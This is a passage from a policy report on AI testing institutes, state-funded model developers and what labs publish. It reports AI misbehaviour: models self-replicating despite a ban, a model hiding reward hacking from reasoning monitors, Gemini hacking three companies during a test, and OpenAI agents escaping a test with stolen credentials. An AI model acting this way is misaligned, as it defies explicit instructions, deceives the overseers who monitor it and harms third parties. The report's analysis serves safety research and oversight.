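The British government added £120 million to UK AISI's funding in October. If spread over four years, this would raise the institute's annual budget from £60 million to £90 million. The institute could build more tests like Zero Energy and compete a little better for staff, but more money would not have given it access to Mythos 5.1 in September.

British ministers have moved towards legal powers before without putting them in place. In reply to an earlier parliamentary inquiry, the government promised to consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and to give the institute a basis in law, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. Even then, the aim was to strengthen voluntary cooperation. In July 2025, Clark answered a question about mandatory testing by promising legislation on AI (*Artificial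 Intelligence*, 2025). Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

The government then took a narrower approach. On 12 October, the day after the Telegraph's story, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that Britain could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks of their own technology, and promised to consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services. The government tabled an amendment a week later. Telecompaper reported in *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* that the details would come in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

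The clause would give the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests and punish those that refuse. The government could apply these powers to a foreign developer by treating it as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre relied on its model. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objected that ministers had introduced such broad powers at the last main stage for amendments, leaving Parliament perhaps a single day to examine them.

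Smith also warned that regulation could cause Britain to lose access to the best models. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the European Union. The higher European figure is consistent with this warning, because the EU has stricter rules on AI. But the difference is only four percentage points, and European laws on privacy or competition could also explain it.

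Regulating customers is a sensible way for a country without its own frontier developer to gain some control. Britain can stop a British power station from relying on an untested model, even though it cannot be sure that a company in San Francisco would obey an order to hand over an unreleased one. The clause would give less protection against harm from models with no important British customers, such as one that a criminal abroad uses to attack British hospitals.

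In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) proposed a more complete system. It praised UK AISI but pointed out that the institute is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access, disclosure of incidents or action when the institute and a company disagree about a risk. The report identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to obtain models, verify companies' claims independently and stop a release. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* reported that a research group had also called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access and set conditions for release.

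Keeping the regulator separate from the institute would have advantages. Engineers may speak more openly to a tester that cannot fine their employer, and companies have often voluntarily fixed the faults UK AISI found. But the regulator would still need the institute's evidence, so a company might become more guarded with both. Parliament could reduce this problem by requiring companies to provide models while protecting them from penalties for faults they disclose and repair.

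Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, suggest making the institute less dependent on early access to models. The institute could help set standards for British firms that check AI systems, with Inspect as their common software, and study how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Much of this work does not require access to unreleased models, so neither a company nor the White House could easily stop it. But it would require a wider mandate, and ministers would not learn from it what the next frontier model can do.

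The committee recognised that most of the leading developers are in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. It is gathering evidence on an international convention on AI safety that Britain could pursue in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. A narrower agreement with Washington on access to American models might be easier to reach. The two governments could test new models at the same time and share urgent findings, as they did with Kimi K3, and the United States could still limit who else saw them. The agreement would be weaker than a law, but the White House would have to break it openly to shut British testers out again.

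## State institutes that train their own large models

State institutes that train their own large models can test them without a company's permission, so they avoid the access problems that British and American government testers face. They also do much the same work as corporate labs. If public money alone makes developers more cautious or more open, these institutes should be more cautious or more open than companies that build similar models.

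### The Beijing Academy of AI

In May 2019, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), several universities and a group of companies published the Beijing AI Principles, 15 short rules for AI research, use and governance. One was that developers should share their work on open platforms so that nobody could monopolise data. Another was to encourage research into the risks of superintelligence, four years before the Bletchley Park summit. The principles included no way to check whether anyone followed them, so they are better evidence of the academy's intentions than of its actions.

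In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3. This comparison overstates the difference in scale, because WuDao used only some of its parameters for each input. The academy later published the weights of much smaller language models called Aquila, along with large collections of Chinese training text. Its recent models mostly handle images and video or control robots. Tang Jie, who led the WuDao project, co-founded Z.ai, which makes the GLM models.

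BAAI has promoted safety mainly by bringing experts together. In March 2024 it helped host a meeting in Beijing where Chinese and Western scientists proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross, such as copying itself without human approval. Yi Zeng, who led the work on the 2019 principles, now works at the separate Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) developed *ForesightSafety Bench*, a set of tests for frontier risks, at that institute.

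### The Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai AI Laboratory, founded in 2020 with the city government's backing, makes the Intern family of models. Intern-S1, a model for scientific work released in July 2025, has about 241 billion parameters. Its successor, released in February 2026, has about a trillion. The lab publishes the weights of both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use. Building Intern-S1 on Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, saved the lab much of the cost of training.

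The lab's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that AI safety should improve as fast as AI capabilities. He calls this the "45-degree law", after the line that equal progress would follow on a graph. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) proposed red lines for extreme risks and "yellow lines" to warn that a model was approaching them. The paper presented yellow lines as an addition to existing company policies, including Anthropic's.

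The lab's safety work also has political support. In February 2025, several leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, described it as China's self-declared counterpart to the AI safety institutes. In July 2025, an official from China's main economic planning agency confirmed that the government had supported the association and praised the 45-degree law, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*.

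### How the Shanghai thresholds work

In July 2025 Shanghai AI Lab published its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, an independent Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety. The framework covers misuse, accidents, loss of human control and wider harm to society.

Assessors set a threshold by considering where someone might use a model, who or what could cause harm, and which abilities the harm would require. For a cyberattack, they might imagine a criminal with modest skills who rents anonymous servers and needs a model that can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. A red line is an outcome that society should not accept, and a yellow line is a specific scenario that could lead to it.

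These lines divide models into three zones. Developers can release a model in the green zone with routine monitoring. A model in the yellow zone needs stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. If a model is in the red zone, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk falls.

### What the risk assessments found

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the thresholds to 18 models from Chinese, American and European developers. For some of the tests the lab used Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. It placed none of the models in the red zone:

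| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| AI research outside human control | All models green |
| Deception | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The lab could not rule out yellow for most models |

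The lab also tested whether groups of AI agents would work together to commit fraud, but did not assign a zone.

In the self-replication test, a model ran as an online service on a cluster of computers. When requests overloaded the service, the model had to restore it to health. It had an operations manual and permission to start more copies of itself, and three running copies were enough. Each model had ten trials. In a variation for four of the models, the researchers told the model not to use any of the cluster's resources:

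| Model | Copied itself | Made more copies than needed | Copied itself despite the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, without reasoning | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Starting more copies is a normal way to deal with heavy traffic, so the first column mainly measures competence. The results in the other two columns are more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4 broke an explicit instruction in every trial, which the lab overlooked when it called the model "consistently conservative" for never making more copies than it needed. The test did not show that a closed model could escape from its developer, because each copy of Claude was a new program that sent requests to Anthropic, and Anthropic could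 have cut it off.

Whether a model has crossed the red line can depend on how the line is defined. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024) concluded that Qwen2.5-72B and a Llama model from Meta had crossed it. Pan and colleagues, who work at Fudan University, a public university in Shanghai, counted a model as crossing the line if it could make a working copy of itself. The Shanghai lab later tested the same two models and found that neither had crossed the lab's own red line.

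The lab's second assessment (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) covered 13 newer models. Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models had become much more persuasive, and that a model could become dishonest on unrelated subjects when only 1% to 5% of its additional training data was flawed. A new training method reduced the models' own susceptibility to persuasion by up to 62%. Written safety reminders gave only superficial protection against agents that picked up unsafe habits as they worked.

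The results from July 2025 are now out of date. In August 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. These figures come from Concordia AI's own monitoring platform, which started in 2025 with models from 15 developers, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*.

According to the newsletter Import AI, the Shanghai lab's concerns and results resembled those of Western researchers. Neither of the lab's assessments of frontier risks included its own Intern models, so it acted more like a government testing institute than a developer checking its own product, and it had no sales to lose from a bad result.

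### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai

DeepSeek, a company that grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, publishes the weights of its main models under a licence with few restrictions. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen models but kept some of the best closed, including Qwen3-Max and, according to the newsletter *AI Under Heaven—01*, Qwen-3.7. DeepSeek is therefore about as open with its weights as the state labs, and Alibaba is somewhat less open.

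DeepSeek and Alibaba have published less than the Shanghai lab about severe risks. DeepSeek included safety tests in its 2025 *Nature* article on the R1 model, mostly on harmful answers and jailbreaks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 developers that have published policies for severe risks, and neither company is among them. Chinese companies have made safety promises through an industry body, but Concordia AI found their accounts of how they keep those promises fairly generic. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* pointed out that DeepSeek was missing from the second round.

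Z.ai has gone further than either company by publishing guidance with Concordia AI, in November 2026, on releasing open-weight models. The guidance is a companion to the Shanghai framework, whose original yellow zone relied partly on controlled deployment. That is impossible once anyone can download a model. Thirteen of the 18 models in the lab's first assessment already had open weights, so their developers could no longer have followed that advice.

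*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers judge an open-weight model by what a skilled attacker could make it do after removing its safeguards. The model should therefore cross a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. If it is in the yellow zone, the developer can offer it to approved researchers or release it in stages. If it crosses a red line, the developer should withhold the weights.

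Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners for testing, then to other users through its own service, and finally as open weights. This gave defenders some time to prepare, but attackers eventually got the same model, and Anthropic's researchers found its safeguards easy to bypass. Z.ai also has a commercial interest in rules that allow it to keep publishing weights. Even so, Z.ai, a private company, has helped write guidance on the risks of open weights that is more detailed than BAAI's 2019 principles.

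### Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 40B in May 2023. Its licence at first required companies to pay royalties on larger revenues, but TII dropped the charge within days and adopted the Apache 2.0 licence. In September 2023, TII released Falcon 180B, then one of the largest open-weight models, under a stricter licence that limited companies' freedom to sell access to the model as a service.

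TII trained the early Falcon models mainly on filtered web pages. It published about 600 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of this data, about a sixth of the 3.5 trillion it used for Falcon 180B. TII warned users that the model would reproduce stereotypes from the internet and advised them to take their own precautions.

TII has since concentrated on smaller models that are cheaper to run. The largest in its Falcon-H1 family, from May 2025, has 34 billion parameters, and a reasoning model it released in January 2026 has 7 billion.

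### BLOOM

More than 1,000 researchers worked on BLOOM, a large language model released in July 2022, through a project called BigScience. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated the project, and France provided computing time on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and could write in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The researchers chose and documented its training sources collectively and published much of the data.

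Anyone could download BLOOM, but its licence banned uses such as giving medical advice or generating false information to harm others. The team tested it for bias and toxic language. Few people worried at the time that such a model might help with a serious cyberattack. BigScience has ended. BLOOM is still available, but newer and much smaller models outperform it.

### Apertus

Switzerland's Apertus is the most open of these models. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that offers Apertus to Swiss businesses, emphasised that outsiders could inspect any part of the training process.

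The Apertus team trained its model on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. It excluded websites whose owners had opted out of data collection by AI developers, even if they opted out after their pages had been collected. A developer seeking the highest possible benchmark score would have had little reason to discard usable text. The team also ran standard tests for bias, toxic language and compliance with harmful requests. Apertus uses the Apache 2.0 licence.

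CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 of Apertus in July and promised regular updates. The new version can work with more than text, reason before answering and handle longer documents, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Hack Apertus, a series of events for people building on the model, runs from October 2026 to May 2027.

### The cases compared

| Developer | Main funder | Purpose | Weights | Training data | Published risk evaluation |
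|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAAI | Beijing city government, science ministry | Research and shared tools | Open for Aquila | Some collections published | Principles and general benchmarks |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government | AI for science, safety research | Open for Intern-S1 and its successor | Some collections published | Two frontier risk reports on other developers' models |
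| TII (Falcon) | Abu Dhabi government | National AI industry | Open, with limits on some models | Part of the web data published | Warnings about bias |
| BigScience (BLOOM) | French public computing time, researchers' employers | Multilingual research | Open, with banned uses | Documented and largely published | Bias and toxic language |
| Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | Swiss public universities and supercomputing centre | A transparent national model | Open | Outsiders can reconstruct it | Bias, toxic language and harmful requests |
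| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | Commercial AI | Open | Secret | Harmful answers and jailbreaks |
| Alibaba | Company revenue | Products and cloud services | Mostly open | Secret | No policy on METR's list |

### National prestige and military use

Critics suspect that state labs serve military aims. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted American exports to BAAI, which it accused of developing large AI models and chips for defence. BAAI replied that it was a non-profit research institution and that the decision had no factual basis. TII has research centres for autonomous robotics and directed energy. Both fields have military uses, but this is not evidence that TII's Falcon models do.

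American officials have made similar accusations against companies. A White House memo that became public in November 2025 accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military, which Alibaba denied. An army can also get an open-weight model without a state lab. Researchers linked to the Chinese military have adapted Meta's Llama, although its licence prohibited military use.

Others see national models as expensive advertising. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* argues that China's support for open models helps spread its technical standards in developing countries. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of a Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation in July 2026. Falcon also brought Abu Dhabi far more attention than its small AI workforce would otherwise have attracted.

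A model can bring prestige and still be useful. EPFL's *Apertus* describes the project as a way to strengthen AI expertise in Switzerland. The model also supports Swiss German and Romansh, which large companies have little commercial reason to prioritise. The objection that state models are built for prestige is stronger when a state trains a general model merely to own one, since it could adapt a better open-weight model for much less money, as the Shanghai lab did with Qwen3.

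### Funding, law or a place behind the leaders

State institutes and companies both publish model weights, so state funding does not explain the practice. A better explanation is that all these developers were behind the leaders in closed models and had less to lose by giving their work away. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that open releases attract investors and skilled staff. They also suit Chinese firms that lack the chips to serve many users while training their next models. Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of some of its best models fits this explanation. No state institute has led the world in general-purpose models, so nobody knows whether one would keep publishing weights if it did.

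Government policy also matters, but it affects state labs and companies alike. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) concluded in *Beyond DeepSeek* that Beijing's support played a substantial role in the success of open-weight models but was not the only cause. In his speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness", a slogan that Chinese officials have used since 2017 for sharing technology in general. The government has also paid more attention to the risks. The 2025 version of its AI safety framework discussed open models in much more detail, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and the Jamestown Foundation expects that China may set different rules for different levels of risk.

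All five state-funded developers published at least some of their training data, while DeepSeek and Alibaba kept theirs secret. The law partly explains this difference. The Apertus team designed its data policy to comply with Swiss data protection and copyright law and the European Union's AI Act. But the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit founded by a philanthropist, also published the full training data for its OLMo models in 2024. Developers that don't need to sell their models have less reason to hide their data, whether taxpayers or donors fund them.

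Public funding does least to explain how cautious an institute is. Only the Shanghai lab has published broad tests for severe risks. Its director is committed to the subject, and the lab has a semi-official role in China's safety policy. In Abu Dhabi, G42, an AI company with close ties to the emirate's rulers, did more than TII, the state institute. Both promised at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to publish policies for severe risks, but METR's list of published policies includes only G42's. G42 has Microsoft as an investor and needs American permission to buy advanced chips, so it had stronger reasons than TII to reassure foreigners that it would handle powerful AI safely.

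## What each side publishes and what it withholds

Chinese state labs and companies both publish model weights, but DeepSeek keeps its training data secret while the Shanghai lab has released some of its own. A developer can therefore be open in one respect and closed in another. The main things it can publish are papers, the code and data behind them, model weights, and findings about risk, such as a test result or an account of an accident. The usual rules are:

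| What can be open | State-funded institutes | Corporate labs |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Funders require free access to published papers and can hold up later grants | Managers approve papers, and employment contracts bind staff to their decision |
| Code and data | Funders expect researchers to explain how others can get the data, with exceptions for privacy and security | The company decides, though EU law requires a summary of a model's training data |
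| Model weights | No general rule, so the institute or its government decides | The company decides, sometimes after a risk test that it designed |
| Findings about risk | The institute and its ministers decide, and secrecy laws bind staff | The company decides most of what to disclose, and confidentiality agreements bind staff |

### Publicly funded research

Public funders apply their strictest rules to papers. UKRI requires the researchers it funds to make any article submitted since April 2022 free to read as soon as a journal publishes it. The article must also explain how to get the underlying data, or why the data can't be accessed. In the United States, NSF grant holders deposit their papers in a public repository and list them in annual reports. A researcher whose reports are overdue may have to wait for new funding.

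These rules apply only to papers that researchers choose to publish, so leaving a result unpublished doesn't break them. Academics have a motive to publish because universities hire and promote people largely on their papers. Canada strengthened this incentive by counting papers when it evaluated its three institutes. The incentive is weaker for failed experiments, which journals are less likely to publish, and weaker still for civil servants at testing institutes, who don't need papers to keep their jobs.

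Defence work is the oldest exception to open publication. A 1985 US presidential directive established that basic research should stay unrestricted unless the government classifies it, so that researchers would know in advance which work they could not publish. As the Alan Turing Institute moves towards defence, it will probably publish less of its research, even if its formal publication policy stays the same.

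### What UK AISI leaves out

UK AISI gives away its Inspect software and published its persuasion experiments in *Science*, but it keeps many of its test tasks private. In May 2024 it released results for five language models under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, so customers could not tell which company had made which model. All five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. By 2026 the institute was naming models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, in its reports on hacking. Other governments may learn more than the public does, since the institute lists "collaborating and sharing findings with allies" among its tasks.

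The institute has good reasons to withhold its test tasks and the details of attacks. Withholding companies' secrets is harder to justify, because customers may need that information. But companies hand over their models voluntarily and could stop if the institute published their secrets. The institute therefore publishes less than it could to keep its access, and outsiders cannot judge how much it leaves out for this reason.

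The institute also has no consistent rule about publishing dangerous knowledge. The persuasion paper identified which kinds of training made a chatbot better at changing political opinions, information a propagandist could use. The institute evidently thought that informing the public and lawmakers mattered more than that risk. But it withheld its hardest hacking tasks.

### GPT-2 and the argument for holding back

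In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in fairly convincing prose. Researchers normally published the weights of such models along with the paper. OpenAI released only a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news, spam and false identities.

OpenAI then released larger versions of the model in stages: one with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Between releases, it watched for misuse, and outside partners studied whether readers believed the model's text and whether software could detect it. By November the company had found no strong evidence of misuse.

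Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of preventing other researchers from checking its work. The delay in releasing the full model was also easy to get around. In August 2019 two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

OpenAI was wrong about the immediate danger of GPT-2, but releasing it in stages was sensible, because a developer that starts with a small release can stop if something goes wrong. Z.ai used a similar sequence for GLM-5.3 seven years later. With GPT-2, OpenAI also established that an AI lab could treat publication as a safety decision, and companies have since used that argument to justify secrecy that suits them commercially. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 omitted the model's size, its training data and the computing power used. The company cited competition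 and safety, and outsiders could not tell how much each had counted.

### Review before publication

Most large companies review their researchers' papers before submission, looking for trade secrets, patentable ideas and personal data, and sometimes for conclusions that could embarrass the company. In 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added an extra review for "sensitive topics" and had told some authors not to present its technology negatively. That December Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, left after managers asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove her name from it. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

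Google DeepMind later tightened its review of research papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, which had spoken to seven current and former researchers, reported that the lab had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also had to convince more colleagues before publishing. One said they could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer today, referring to the neural network design that Google researchers described in a 2017 paper and that OpenAI later used to build ChatGPT.

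According to the same report, the lab had blocked a paper on weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against a rival. A person close to the lab replied that the lab routinely published security flaws after giving the affected company time to fix them. The embargo makes sense as a business decision, since Google had given its competitors their most important tool for free. Blocking the ChatGPT paper is harder to justify, because the rival's customers were exposed to those weaknesses.

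Former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune in 2024 that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of very advanced AI. He thought the company's communications and lobbying teams had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish. Kokotajlo was not a neutral witness, since he had left OpenAI because he distrusted its handling of those risks. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine.

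A company can write a great deal about safety in general terms. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles published on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025. "Safe" and related words appeared 13 times in 2016 and 687 times in 2024. Only 16 of the articles (4%) used "ethics" or a related word, most of them once, compared with 17% of OpenAI's research publications. The yearly counts are not adjusted for the number of articles, so some of the growth may reflect more articles being published. The counts also don't show whether OpenAI disclosed anything it would have preferred to hide.

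### Open weights and second thoughts

Companies have moved both toward and away from releasing model weights. Meta's Llama models became the best-known American open-weight family, and in July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them. A year later he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released.

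After GPT-2, OpenAI kept the weights of its main language models private for almost six years, then released two open-weight models, gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before the release, its staff retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, which was a more demanding test than checking its ordinary answers. The retrained model stayed below the level that OpenAI's own policy classed as high risk.

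Both companies still had a commercial reason for what they did. Open weights help a developer that wants others to build on its technology, and the developer gives up little by releasing them as long as it sells better closed models. No public rule prevented Meta from becoming more cautious or obliged OpenAI to publish anything.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Companies sometimes publish far more about their results than about the systems that produced them. In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten problems, found by an early version of its Astra model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimates that finding them took about $2,000 of computing at OpenAI's list prices. On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with results on 372 mathematical problems, all from a model it had not released.

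OpenAI published an unusual amount of supporting material with the October release. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* lists computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs, summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results, and an estimate of the computing power used. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it made progress on roughly 9% of them. Researchers often leave out their failures, but the number of problems attempted lets readers estimate how often the model succeeds.

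OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722 because of a mistaken plus or minus sign. The mistake invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on the same construction, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI recorded the withdrawal and its cause in the public repository.

An advisory group of mathematicians asked companies to stop testing proprietary models on advanced problems. OpenAI followed some of the group's advice on publication but rejected that request, arguing that it needed such tests to develop better tools for scientists. The mathematicians have a point, because a proof does not show how the model found it, so others cannot build on the method.

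Still, a proof from a closed model is useful because readers can check every step without access to the model. To test a company's claim that its model will not deceive users, however, an outsider needs the model itself and preferably its training records. OpenAI's openness with mathematics is therefore weak evidence that it would be equally open about risk.

### Google's account of a training mistake

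Google disclosed a finding of that second kind in the same month. Models in training sometimes learn shortcuts that earn a high score, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking and often catch it by reading the model's written reasoning. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning as well, so the model could avoid the penalty by leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning.

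*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from a short passage deep in Google's safety report. Over a run with a penalty on the model's reasoning, signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, while words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by about 26%, there were about four times as many unmentioned ones at the end as at the start. In a similar run without the penalty, the frequency of words about hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

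The run was small and Google did not use it for any product, but the result matters to every developer that monitors its models by reading their reasoning. A company that saw only the 61% fall might have concluded that its training had worked. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

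Google's full *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of human control, and has sections on independent testing for the first three. Google also disclosed its own mistake in the report, though no government had ordered it to. A publicly funded researcher could hardly have discovered the mistake, because that required records of the company's training runs.

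Google was much less forthcoming about a more embarrassing event. In May 2026 its Gemini model broke into three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Google confirms Gemini hacked into three companies during cybersecurity test months ago* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Google confirmed this only in September, after an investigation by The Wall Street Journal. Within a month, the company had volunteered a failure that hurt nobody and could help other researchers, and had admitted under pressure to one that had victims and possible legal consequences.

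### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic comparison of companies' openness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities first published in 2023. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes 100 yes-or-no questions about how a company builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. Each yes earns one point, and the highest scores in the first edition were between 47 and 54.

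*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the latest edition, covers 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their main models. The researchers compiled the reports for the other six, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, scored 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. The researchers suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little by reaching the top. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did much better, particularly on questions about data and computing power, perhaps because business customers ask for such details before signing a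 contract.

The fall from 58 overstates how much companies changed, because the 2025 edition added questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and scored several companies for the first time, including xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) still treats the drop as a real decline. According to Stanford HAI, the 13 companies share almost nothing about the environmental or social effects of their models.

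DeepSeek scored 32 on the index and Alibaba 26, although both publish model weights. Weights don't show where the training data came from or how many people the model has harmed. The index has no scores for state-funded developers. Switzerland's Apertus would probably do very well on the questions about data and less well on those about use, since its developers cannot see how people use downloaded copies.

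### Staff who speak to outsiders

Much of what the public knows about risk inside companies comes from employees. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The dispute goes back to July, when a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the incident and asked METR to investigate. METR published a detailed report in late August.

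OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals concerned safety or speaking out. It did not specify what they had shared or with whom.

The three dismissed researchers believe OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. All three feared the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing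 openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the material and the policies. A company needs confidentiality rules, and an employee can break one for a good reason. OpenAI let METR publish its report, so it was not hiding the incident. But even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may discourage others, because staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs over sensitive information but do not know exactly what was forbidden. Investigators like METR depend on employees to answer questions fully, and those employees will now have reason to consult a lawyer first.

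Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had dismissed two other researchers in 2024 for alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he had shared a safety document with outside researchers for feedback.

Public employees are not obviously freer to speak out than corporate ones. UK AISI's staff are civil servants, and Britain's Official Secrets Act makes some damaging disclosures about security or defence a crime, whereas an OpenAI researcher mainly risks losing a job or being sued. Staff at the Alan Turing Institute had a safer route when they complained to its regulator, the Charity Commission. They had that route because the institute is a charity, and the source of its funding had little to do with it.

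### Does openness make AI safer?

Supporters of openness argue that outside researchers find faults that developers miss, which lets people fix them, and that publishing mistakes helps others avoid repeating them. Opponents reply that attackers read the same papers and download the same models. Both effects are real, so it helps to compare how much defenders and attackers would each gain from a particular release, and to consider how soon attackers would have obtained it anyway.

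Google's training mistake is an easy case for disclosure, since publishing it helps developers monitor their models and gives criminals almost nothing. Publishing a newly discovered software flaw is riskier, because attackers may use it before anyone has repaired it. Security researchers usually tell the software's owner privately and publish after an agreed delay, often 90 days. This protects users while the owner repairs the flaw, with a deadline so that the owner can't ignore it.

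Model weights are the hardest case, because a developer can't recall them after release and no repair reaches every copy. UK AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months at hacking, so keeping weights private gives defenders perhaps half a year to prepare before attackers can download something similar. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair their software, but it gives little reason to expect permanent safety from closed models.

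Even mathematical results can do harm. One of the ten problems in OpenAI's August release was in lattice cryptography, the basis of newer encryption standards, and a strong enough result in that field could help someone break codes.

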